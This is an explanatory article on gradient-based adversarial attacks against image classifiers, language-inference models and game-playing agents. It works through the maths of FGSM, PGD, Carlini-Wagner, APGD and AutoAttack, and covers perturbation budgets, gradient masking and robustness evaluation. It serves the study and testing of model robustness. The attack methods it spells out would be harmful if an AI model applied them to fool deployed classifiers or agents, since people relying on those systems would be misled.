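# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers, language inference models and reinforcement-learning agents

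## Three kinds of model and what an attacker may change

A gradient-based adversarial attack finds a small change to a model's input that makes the model fail. It uses derivatives of the model's error, which engineers already compute when they train a neural network. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed on purpose, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. In 2013, two research groups independently found how to produce such inputs by gradient optimization, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Much of the later work dealt with image classifiers, but researchers have since used the same attacks on language models and on agents that play video games.

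Most published attack results are percentages, but these measure different things for a model that labels images, a model that judges pairs of sentences and a model that acts, so they don't show whether the same attack damages all three equally. The image case is the best defined of the three, but it is still hard. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small bounded changes a "toy" problem, with a clear limit on the attacker and a clear score, and note that it is still largely unsolved.

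### Loss, input gradient and budget

All of these attacks start from a loss L(θ, x, y), where θ is the model's weights, x is the input and y is the right answer. The loss grows as the model's answer moves away from y. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. The input gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) is the derivative of the loss with respect to each input value. If its entry for one pixel is 3, raising that pixel by 0.01 adds about 0.03 to the loss; if the entry is −3, lowering the pixel by 0.01 does the same. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for differentiating a network, computes all the entries together. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this gradient in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the signs of the entries.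 Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and moves the input back into the allowed set after each one.

According to Rando and colleagues, researchers adopted a limit on distance from the original image, as a proxy for visual similarity, because an attacker could otherwise swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. The classifier's output would change, but it would still be correct. The perturbation, δ, is the change the attacker adds to the input, and the budget, ε, is the maximum size of δ in a stated norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single input value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

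Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255 on an 8-bit scale. Researchers commonly divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why budgets appear as fractions. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value in an image by up to 8 on the original scale, about 3 percent of the full range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels in three color channels, so the attacker can change 3,072 values at once.

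An L2 budget is shared across all the values in an input, so a large change to one leaves less for the others. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the budgets for its public leaderboard of image classifiers at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in L-infinity on ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget, so a classifier's scores on the two tests are not interchangeable.

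Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, set comparable limits for the three norms. For an input with d values, they allow a change of ε in L-infinity, ε√d in L2 and εd in L1, which is the size in each norm of changing every value by ε. Their game-playing agents receive four grayscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, so d is 28,224. With ε at 0.001, an L-infinity attacker can move each value by only a quarter of one 8-bit gray level, and saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase that change. An L1 attacker with the matching limit can make changes that total about 28, enough to switch 28 values from black to white. One such L1 attack, on the game Pong, added a false ball below the real one.

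The choice of budget is partly a matter of judgment. Goodfellow and colleagues based theirs on the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. Croce and colleagues use thresholds from the literature, chosen so that the true label should stay the same throughout the allowed set. Handwritten digits tolerate much larger changes than photographs because nearly all their pixels are either ink or blank paper, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used 0.3 of the range for them. They also note that the budget has an upper limit, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniform gray, which a classifier can label correctly only by luck.

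*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the changes the leaderboard's standard attack makes at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This is a serious objection to using the budget to predict what a stealthy attacker could do to a deployed system. It matters less for comparing two classifiers, since both are tested with the same budget.

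### The three targets

An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a label. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes small filters across the image, so each layer combines neighboring values and responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which has much less of this structure built in. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector with a learned linear map, adds a vector for the patch's position, and then relates the patches by attention, which lets every patch draw on every other. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 patches becomes a sequence of 196 vectors. At the start of training, the position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbors.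 Both designs take the same pixels as input, so an attacker's budget of 4/255 means the same thing for both.

In natural-language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presents 570,152 such pairs, most of them from crowd workers who wrote hypotheses for photo captions. For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" is labelled as entailing the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". Premises average 14.1 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and hypotheses 8.3. The right answer is sometimes a matter of opinion. Of the pairs that five annotators labelled, all five agreed on 58 percent, and for nearly all the rest the label is the majority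 view.

A transformer-based NLI model represents each word or word piece as a vector, called a token embedding. These vectors are continuous, so an input gradient exists, but an attacker who has to submit real text can use only the vectors of actual tokens.

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a game, and chooses an action. The action changes the environment, may bring a reward, and leads to a new observation. The agent's policy is the function it uses to choose an action from an observation. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, such as one full game. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual training objective as the sum of γᵗrₜ over the steps t, where rₜ is the reward at step t and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for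 less. Huang and colleagues score their agents by the undiscounted total, averaged over ten episodes.

An attacker can interfere with an agent in more places than with a classifier. Wu and colleagues list the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policy. The gradient attacks described here change only the observations. In Pong, for example, they slightly alter the image the agent receives without moving the ball in the game. They also need a substitute for the right answer y, because nobody has labeled the correct move for each screen.

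### What the attacker knows, and how a defender can train

NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Access to the target's gradients is what matters for gradient attacks. Few real attackers have this access, but researchers assume it to test the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation from a different model's gradients and presents the perturbed input to the target.

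The source and target models may be closely related. Mądry and colleagues report separate accuracies on CIFAR-10 for perturbations generated from the target network itself, from an independently trained copy, and from a copy trained only on unaltered images. Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction for game agents, between source policies trained with the same learning algorithm as the target and those trained with a different one. A transfer result therefore depends on both models, and a low success rate may mean that the target is robust or only that the source is a poor match for it.

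Adversarial training is training on perturbed inputs that the training program computes against the model as it learns. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of perturbations that the budget allows, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed δ that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the attacked inputs. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice the program runs a few steps of PGD on each batch and updates the weights on the perturbed examples. The objective includes only perturbations in S, so it doesn't constrain the loss for perturbations outside S, such as those allowed by a larger ε or a different norm.

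### Three scores without a common scale

For classifiers the main score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally it would count only inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing that exactly is intractable in general, and Croce and colleagues note that for norm budgets it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore report the share still classified correctly under the attacks they tried, an upper bound on the ideal figure that better attacks can only lower. The leading CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2021 scored 66.58 percent under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks of which three use gradients, and 66.56 percent in an evaluation that added a fifth. That gap is trivial, but a poorly chosen step size or too few steps can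 make a fragile model look robust.

Work on language more often reports attack success rate. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the number of successfully attacked examples divided by the number attacked. When the attacker starts only from inputs that the model gets right, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. In the paper's results for BERT, a widely used language model, on a film-review task, clean accuracy was 93.14 percent and the attack succeeded on 93.51 percent of examples, which leaves a robust accuracy of 6.04 percent. Robust accuracy can't be calculated from the success rate without the clean accuracy. An attack that succeeds half the time leaves a robust accuracy of 45 percent in a model that began at 90 percent, and 30 percent in one that began at 60.

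The limits on the attacker are harder to reconcile than the scores. In text the limit is usually a count of edits, and Hou and colleagues let the attacker change up to a quarter of the words. For an average premise and hypothesis in Bowman and colleagues' collection, the attacker can replace five or six of about 22 words, whereas the pixel attacker changes thousands of values by 3 percent. One kind of limit can't be converted into the other, and the choice of limit can decide the result. On the film-review task, the same attack on the same model succeeded 31.56 percent of the time when it could change 5 percent of the words, and 95.81 percent of the time when it could change 30 percent.

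Limiting an attacker to a few word edits also does not preserve a sentence's meaning in the way that a small pixel budget preserves what a picture shows. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) observe in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that inserting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence. In one of their successful attacks, the premise was that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official limits where such limits are available, and the hypothesis was that there is no assigned value for the maximum concentration in water. The attack replaced "no" with "varying", and the model's prediction changed from contradiction to entailment. A careful human reader might well have changed the label too, in which case the new prediction was not a mistake. Text attacks therefore add checks on fluency and similarity of meaning, but these checks are themselves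 estimates from other models.

The agents observe images, so the attacker's budget is of the same kind as for image classifiers, but success is measured differently. Researchers report how far the agent's average return drops under attack compared with undisturbed play. Each game has its own units of reward, and a percentage loss depends on where zero falls on the game's scale. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, so an agent whose average falls from 21 to 0 has lost 100 percent of its return but still wins about half the points. The budget also applies to each step separately. In a game of a thousand steps, the attacker can make a thousand perturbations within ε, compared with one against a classifier, and each can change the situation in which the agent makes its next choice.

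## How FGSM, PGD and their variants compute a perturbation

A deep network's loss varies irregularly over the allowed perturbations, so the most damaging one is hard to find directly. Gradient attacks therefore approximate the loss as linear around the current input and compute the best step under that approximation. The stronger attacks repeat this calculation from each new position.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

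Write g for the input gradient at the original input. For a small perturbation the loss is roughly linear:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker has to make the rest as large as possible. An L-infinity budget keeps each δᵢ between −ε and ε and puts no limit on their total, which means that the attacker can choose each one separately. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. Doing this for every value gives FGSM:

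δ = ε · sign(g)

Under the linear approximation, the loss grows by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. Each pixel moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 3. The attack requires one run of backpropagation.

The best step depends on the norm. With an L2 budget, it follows the gradient, δ = εg/‖g‖₂, and the predicted gain is ε‖g‖₂. With an L1 budget, it puts the whole change on the value with the largest absolute gradient. For g = (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the L-infinity step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), with a predicted gain of 0.45. The L2 step is about (0.094, −0.031, 0.016), with a gain of 0.32, and the L1 step is (0.1, 0, 0), with a gain of 0.30. If the first pixel reaches black or white before the L1 budget runs out, the attacker moves on to the value with the next-largest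 absolute gradient. L1 attacks therefore tend to change a few pixels drastically, as in the attack that adds a false ball to Pong.

All of these steps push the input away from the correct label. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label uses the loss for that label and reverses the sign of the step to lower that loss.

FGSM is simple, but it was very effective against early networks. Using a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues made a neural network misclassify 89.4 percent of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

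### Many small steps

FGSM takes one large step on the strength of a slope measured at the starting point. Suppose that an input has two values, that an attacker can change each by up to 1 in either direction, and that the loss, counted from its starting level, is

loss = d₁ + 0.5d₂ − 2d₂²

where d₁ and d₂ are the two changes. The slope is always 1 for d₁ and is 0.5 − 4d₂ for d₂. Both slopes are positive at the start, so FGSM raises both values by the full budget and lands on (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.5 there. The true loss is 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, which is lower than before the attack.

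PGD with steps of 0.1 measures the slope again after each step:

| Step | d₁ | d₂ | Loss | Slope for d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.22 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.42 | −0.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.02 | −0.3 |

After the second step the slope for d₂ is negative, so PGD moves d₂ back down. From then on d₂ alternates between 0.1 and 0.2 while d₁ keeps rising, and after ten steps the loss is 1.02. The maximum is 1.03125, at d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0.125. PGD misses it because each step of 0.1 takes d₂ past 0.125.

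On an image, PGD with an L-infinity budget works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point in the allowed set by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each value.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point and move each value by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the allowed set. Any value more than ε from the original goes back to the nearest permitted value, and so does any value below 0 or above 1.
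4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times. Then, if there is computing power to spare, restart from another random point. The attack succeeds on an image if any of the runs does.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

For an L2 budget the step follows the gradient's own direction, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε.

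The number of steps and the step size together determine how much of the budget an attack can use. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of two gray levels each, with a budget of eight. Those steps can cover 14 levels, nearly the full 16 between the lowest and highest values the budget allows for a pixel. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained a model of people's incomes against an attack with a nominal budget of 0.3 but only ten steps of 0.01, starting from the unperturbed input. As they point out, this attack could never move a value by more than 0.10. The projection therefore had no effect, and the nominal budget overstated the attack's size threefold.

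*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced PGD's loop under an earlier name, the basic iterative method. This method starts from the original image and changes each pixel by one gray level per step. Its rule for the number of steps gives ten for a budget of eight levels. Mądry and colleagues added the random start and the restarts. Another variant adds momentum, so that each step keeps part of the direction of earlier ones. According to the *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), this variant, run against several models at once, won both attack competitions at the 2017 NIPS conference.

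### When one step is enough

PGD's extra steps gain nothing over FGSM's single step if the signs of the loss gradient are the same everywhere, as they are for logistic regression with a given label. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum w·x + b and turns it into a probability. The gradient of its loss with respect to x is the weights w times a factor whose size depends on the input but whose sign depends only on the label. Every PGD step therefore moves toward the same corner of the allowed box that FGSM reaches in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact here, meaning that no other perturbation in the box increases the loss more. Their logistic regression for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 percent on clean images and 99 percent on perturbed ones.

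Rivas and Frank's results agree with the algebra. They trained models to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and attacked six numerical fields such as age and weekly working hours. On ordinary logistic regression, FGSM and ten-step PGD gave identical scores to the last reported digit at all three budgets. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, fell from 76.45 to 64.12 percent at the largest budget under both attacks. A network with one hidden layer of 64 units scored 62.77 percent under FGSM and 62.75 percent under PGD. A small network can evidently be so close to linear over the allowed set that the two attacks have nearly the same effect.

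Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 percent of clean images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1 percent under FGSM, 50.0 percent under seven-step PGD and 45.8 percent under 20-step PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overestimated robust accuracy by more than ten points. Mądry and colleagues observe that with small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find a solution close to PGD's. An FGSM score can therefore be accurate for one model and badly wrong for another, so comparing them by FGSM partly measures how curved their losses are.

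### How near PGD comes to the maximum

PGD with 20 steps was a stronger attack than PGD with seven, so another gradient method might be stronger still. To find out, Mądry and colleagues studied how the loss behaves around an image. They first ran PGD 20 times from random points around the same image, and each time the loss rose quickly and then leveled off at a similar value. They then started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

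The runs ended at many separate peaks of almost equal height. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss will find much higher peaks than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They accepted that isolated higher peaks may exist, but argued that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

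This is good evidence for the networks they studied, but agreement among runs does not show that the runs are near the maximum. If a network's gradients were zero almost everywhere, the runs would also agree, because none of them would get far from its starting point. Small differences in loss can also decide whether an image near the boundary between two labels changes label. On their adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2 percent against 40 steps from a single start, 90.4 percent against 40 steps with 20 restarts, and 89.3 percent against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

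Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested the conjecture more directly. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on Mądry and colleagues' networks, using seven fixed step sizes. In every case the loss leveled off below the value that their own method reached by adjusting the step size during the run. A flat loss curve can therefore mean that the steps are too large to increase the loss further, as in the two-value example.

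*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) shows that an attack at one budget can reveal almost nothing about robustness at twice that budget. Durgule trained two copies of a small CNN on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, one against a budget of 0.1 and the other against 0.2. Under PGD at a budget of 0.1, the two models had similar average loss curves, which ended at 0.388 and 0.440, and similar robust accuracies of 72.98 and 75.26 percent. At 0.2, their accuracies were 8.35 and 68.24 percent. Durgule compares the curves at 0.1 with the accuracies at 0.2 and concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a model is, but the similar accuracies at 0.1 would lead one to expect similar curves. Durgule also argues that the step at which a model first fails separates the two more clearly. At 0.1, however, roughly 85 and 89 percent of the images that each model classified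 correctly before the attack survived all of its steps, which leaves limited room for the failure times to differ.

### Changing the loss, the goal and the step size

PGD normally maximizes cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. A classifier computes a raw score zᵢ for each label, converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1, and has a cross-entropy loss of −log p_y, where y is the right label. The gradient of that loss is

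∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ, summed over the wrong labels i

When the network is almost certain of the right label, p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and every term in the loss gradient is close to zero. The L-infinity step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small entry moves its pixel as far as a large one. But limited numerical precision can round an entry to exactly zero, which has no sign, and PGD then leaves that pixel unchanged.

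A network's probabilities can move toward 0 and 1 without the network becoming more robust. Multiplying all its scores by 100 has this effect and changes none of its decisions. Croce and Hein reversed the effect in a defense published by Atzmon and colleagues. In the original defense, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. After they divided the scores by a constant, PGD found far more adversarial examples, even though the classifier's decisions were unchanged.

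*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presented an attack that avoids the problem by leaving out the probabilities. Researchers call it Carlini–Wagner, after its two authors. For a target label t it uses the margin

f(x′) = max( largest zᵢ among the other labels − z_t , 0 )

which falls to zero once t has the highest score. An optional confidence parameter makes the attack continue until t leads by a chosen amount. The goal is different too. The L2 version minimizes ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), so it looks for the shortest perturbation that works instead of the most damaging one within a budget. The constant c balances the two aims, and the attack finds a suitable value by repeated trial, which makes it slow. In return, a tester can read off the robust accuracy at any budget by counting the images whose shortest known perturbation is longer than that budget.

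The same approach works poorly with the L-infinity norm, which penalizes only the largest change. Gradient descent reduces that change while another grows to become the largest, then does the reverse. The paper therefore penalizes all large changes together.

Many researchers now take only the margin loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack and maximize it with PGD. Mądry and colleagues did this with 30 steps and measured 46.8 percent accuracy on their CIFAR-10 network, one percentage point higher than with 20 steps on cross-entropy. The margin loss was therefore slightly less effective on that network, whose gradients were already usable with cross-entropy.

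Croce and Hein's method, Auto-PGD or APGD, removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box, and adds momentum. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after 22 steps, after 41, and then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. In the two-value example, halving the step twice from d₂ = 0.1 would reach the maximum at exactly 0.125.

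They also proposed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It divides the gap between the right label's score and the best wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong z) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both gaps by 100, so the loss doesn't change and a network's overconfidence cannot disable the attack.

Across 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness, the best standard version of PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84 percent with cross-entropy and 50.42 percent with the Carlini–Wagner margin. APGD reduced it further, to 54.00 and 49.46 percent with the same losses and to 48.53 percent with the DLR loss. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin therefore lowered average accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for improving the step size.

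AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings: APGD on cross-entropy; APGD on a targeted form of DLR, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn; FAB, which uses gradients to look for the shortest successful perturbation; and Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients at all. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models without randomness, and in all but one case measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than ten points for 13 of them. Four of their CIFAR-10 results, at budgets of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031, show why a single attack is not enough. The figures are accuracies in percent:

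| Defense | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

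For the first network, the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other, and the combined figure is less than two points below the 45.8 percent from 20-step PGD. So PGD was close to the best available attack on that network, as Mądry and colleagues had argued. A tester using only the cross-entropy loss would have ranked the third network among the most robust classifiers in existence, but it has no robustness.

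### Gradient masking

The last three rows are examples of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist within the budget but following the gradient doesn't lead to them, so the model looks more robust than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine proposed defenses against white-box attacks from papers accepted at a leading conference that year. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets set in the original papers.

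A gradient-based attack can fail because the classifier includes an operation with no useful derivative. For example, a defense called thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. In the defense's original evaluation, the classifier kept 50 percent accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031 against an attack designed for the encoding. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by running the network normally in the forward direction but replacing the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. They also reduced the accuracy of a version with adversarial training from 80 percent to 30 percent, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

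Randomness in a defense can also make gradients misleading. One defense switches off a random selection of a network's units each time the network runs, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Its original evaluation used a single gradient step. Averaging the gradient over ten runs at every step reduced accuracy to zero at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Another defense enlarges each image by a random amount and adds a random border. Its inventors considered an attack over many random choices computationally impossible, but averaging over them reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

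Gradients can also shrink or explode when a defense passes an image through many rounds of computation before classifying it. PixelDefend, which first cleans each image with a generative model, had a reported accuracy of 46 percent. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 9 percent by using an approximate gradient for the cleaning stage.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" found no sign of gradient masking in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and could not reduce its claimed robustness. A measured difference in robustness between two adversarially trained architectures is therefore more likely to be real than one between two models with unusual components.

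### Telling a weak attack from a robust model

An attack that works properly must meet certain conditions on any model, and Athalye and colleagues treat a violation of any of them as a warning of masked gradients. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack must succeed 100 percent of the time, because it can replace the whole image. Success must not fall as the perturbation budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. Many-step attacks should do at least as well as FGSM, and 100,000 random perturbations should not produce an adversarial example where PGD finds none.

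They give the same weight to any case in which an attacker with less information does better. Before anyone broke thermometer encoding, its adversarially trained version already showed this sign, keeping 80 percent accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67 percent under perturbations transferred from another network. In the table above, Square Attack leaves Xiao and colleagues' defense with 20.44 percent accuracy, lower than any of the gradient attacks. The sign can mislead, since Square Attack also left Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network with lower accuracy than the gradient attacks did (88.56 percent against 90.57), and nobody regards that network as broken. A gap of two points suggests that the gradient attack needs more restarts, while a gap of 20 or more casts doubt on the whole evaluation.

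Other signs are visible only in the record of the attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns six of them into automatic tests. A gradient of exactly zero, or an error in computing it, points to an operation that blocks derivatives. If the loss changes by 10 percent or more when the input moves by a tiny random amount, the gradient is probably too noisy to follow. If the best loss is still improving noticeably over the last ten steps, the attack stopped too early. Two flawed evaluations that the paper cites ran PGD for only seven and ten steps.

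Another test detects a programming mistake that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last point of each run, even if only an earlier point had fooled the model. The last point can be worse than an earlier one, as in the two-value example, where the loss falls from 1.03 after the eleventh step to 1.02 after the twelfth. The remaining two tests check for attacks that fail even when the perturbation size is unlimited, and for perturbations that fool a simplified copy of the model but not the complete defense.

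Passing all of these tests does not prove that a model is robust, as Pintor and colleagues stress. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain that standard attacks are not sufficient because researchers developed and tuned them on existing defenses, so they may work poorly on a new one. They ask testers to design an attack for each defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) did this for thirteen defenses, in most cases by constructing a loss on which gradient descent could make progress. According to Pintor and colleagues, all thirteen appeared after the 2019 advice, and their robustness was still overstated.

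For some models, a mathematical proof can limit how many adversarial examples an attack could have missed. The MNIST classifier that best withstood AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's tests came from a training method designed to make such proofs possible. Its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 is provably at least 93.32 percent, and AutoAttack measured 93.96 percent, so the attack could have missed at most 0.64 percent of the test images. Few models allow a check this tight, and *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that defenses with guarantees had not yet matched the robustness of adversarial training.

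## Why small changes to many inputs can change a network's output

A gradient attack can completely change a network's output by changing every pixel too little for a person to notice. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are fragile because they are too linear, and small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear function's output. The researchers who first reported the effect had suspected that deep networks were extremely nonlinear, with tiny pockets of wrong answers close to every image.

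### The linear account

Take a single score w·x, the sum of n inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. A perturbation δ adds w·δ to the score. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, as FGSM does, every input pushes the score the same way. With m as the average size of a weight, the shift is

w·δ = ε·m·n

If a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs with weights of size 0.1, changing each input by 0.01 raises the score by 10 when every change has the same sign as its weight. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.01 × 0.1 × √10,000 = 0.1. A network can therefore be robust to random noise and still fail under a chosen perturbation of the same size.

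FGSM's success was the main evidence for this account, since the attack relies on a linear approximation. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, the attack gave softmax regression, a linear classifier for several labels, an error rate of 99.9 percent. It gave a maxout network, a neural network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, an error rate of 89.4 percent. A convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 87.15 percent with a budget of 0.1, though this is not a tenth of the pixel range, because preprocessing had rescaled the images.

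Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image of a digit steadily along the FGSM direction and recorded the network's score for each label. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of ε, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. An ensemble of twelve networks had an error rate of 91.1 percent when they attacked it as a whole, so the errors were not specific to individual networks.

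Goodfellow and colleagues' account implies that less linear models should resist attacks better. They tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned point. It still mislabeled 55.4 percent of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 percent, compared with 60.6 percent on clean digits. However, RBF networks generalize poorly, and the researchers had trouble training deeper versions. They concluded that linearity makes networks easy to train but also vulnerable to attack.

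### More inputs, but smaller weights

The formula ε·m·n seems to imply that an image with 50 times as many pixels is 50 times as easy to attack. That would be true only if the weights stayed the same size. In practice, engineers give a unit with more inputs smaller starting weights, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that its output doesn't grow with n. The typical weight is then about 1/√n, and the shift becomes

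ε · (1/√n) · n = ε√n

The table illustrates this only for a single linear unit whose weights all have size 1/√n, with a budget of 1/255.

| Input | n | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 color image | 150,528 | 1.52 |
| Four 84 × 84 grayscale Atari frames | 28,224 | 0.66 |
| 32 × 32 color image | 3,072 | 0.22 |
| State of a simulated robot | 17 | 0.016 |

The largest image has 49 times as many inputs as the 32 × 32 one, but the shift is only seven times as large. A random perturbation of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.004 in every row. The robot is the hardest to compare because joint angles and speeds have no 8-bit scale, so 1/255 is an arbitrary budget for them.

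Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extended the √n result to deep networks. The sum of the absolute gradient entries, and with it FGSM's predicted gain, would stay constant as n grows if the entries shrank like 1/n. They proved that the entries shrink only like 1/√n, so the sum grows like √n. Each gradient entry is a sum over all the paths from an input to an output, and the standard starting weights exactly offset the number of paths, so the result depends only on the number of inputs and not on the network's layout.

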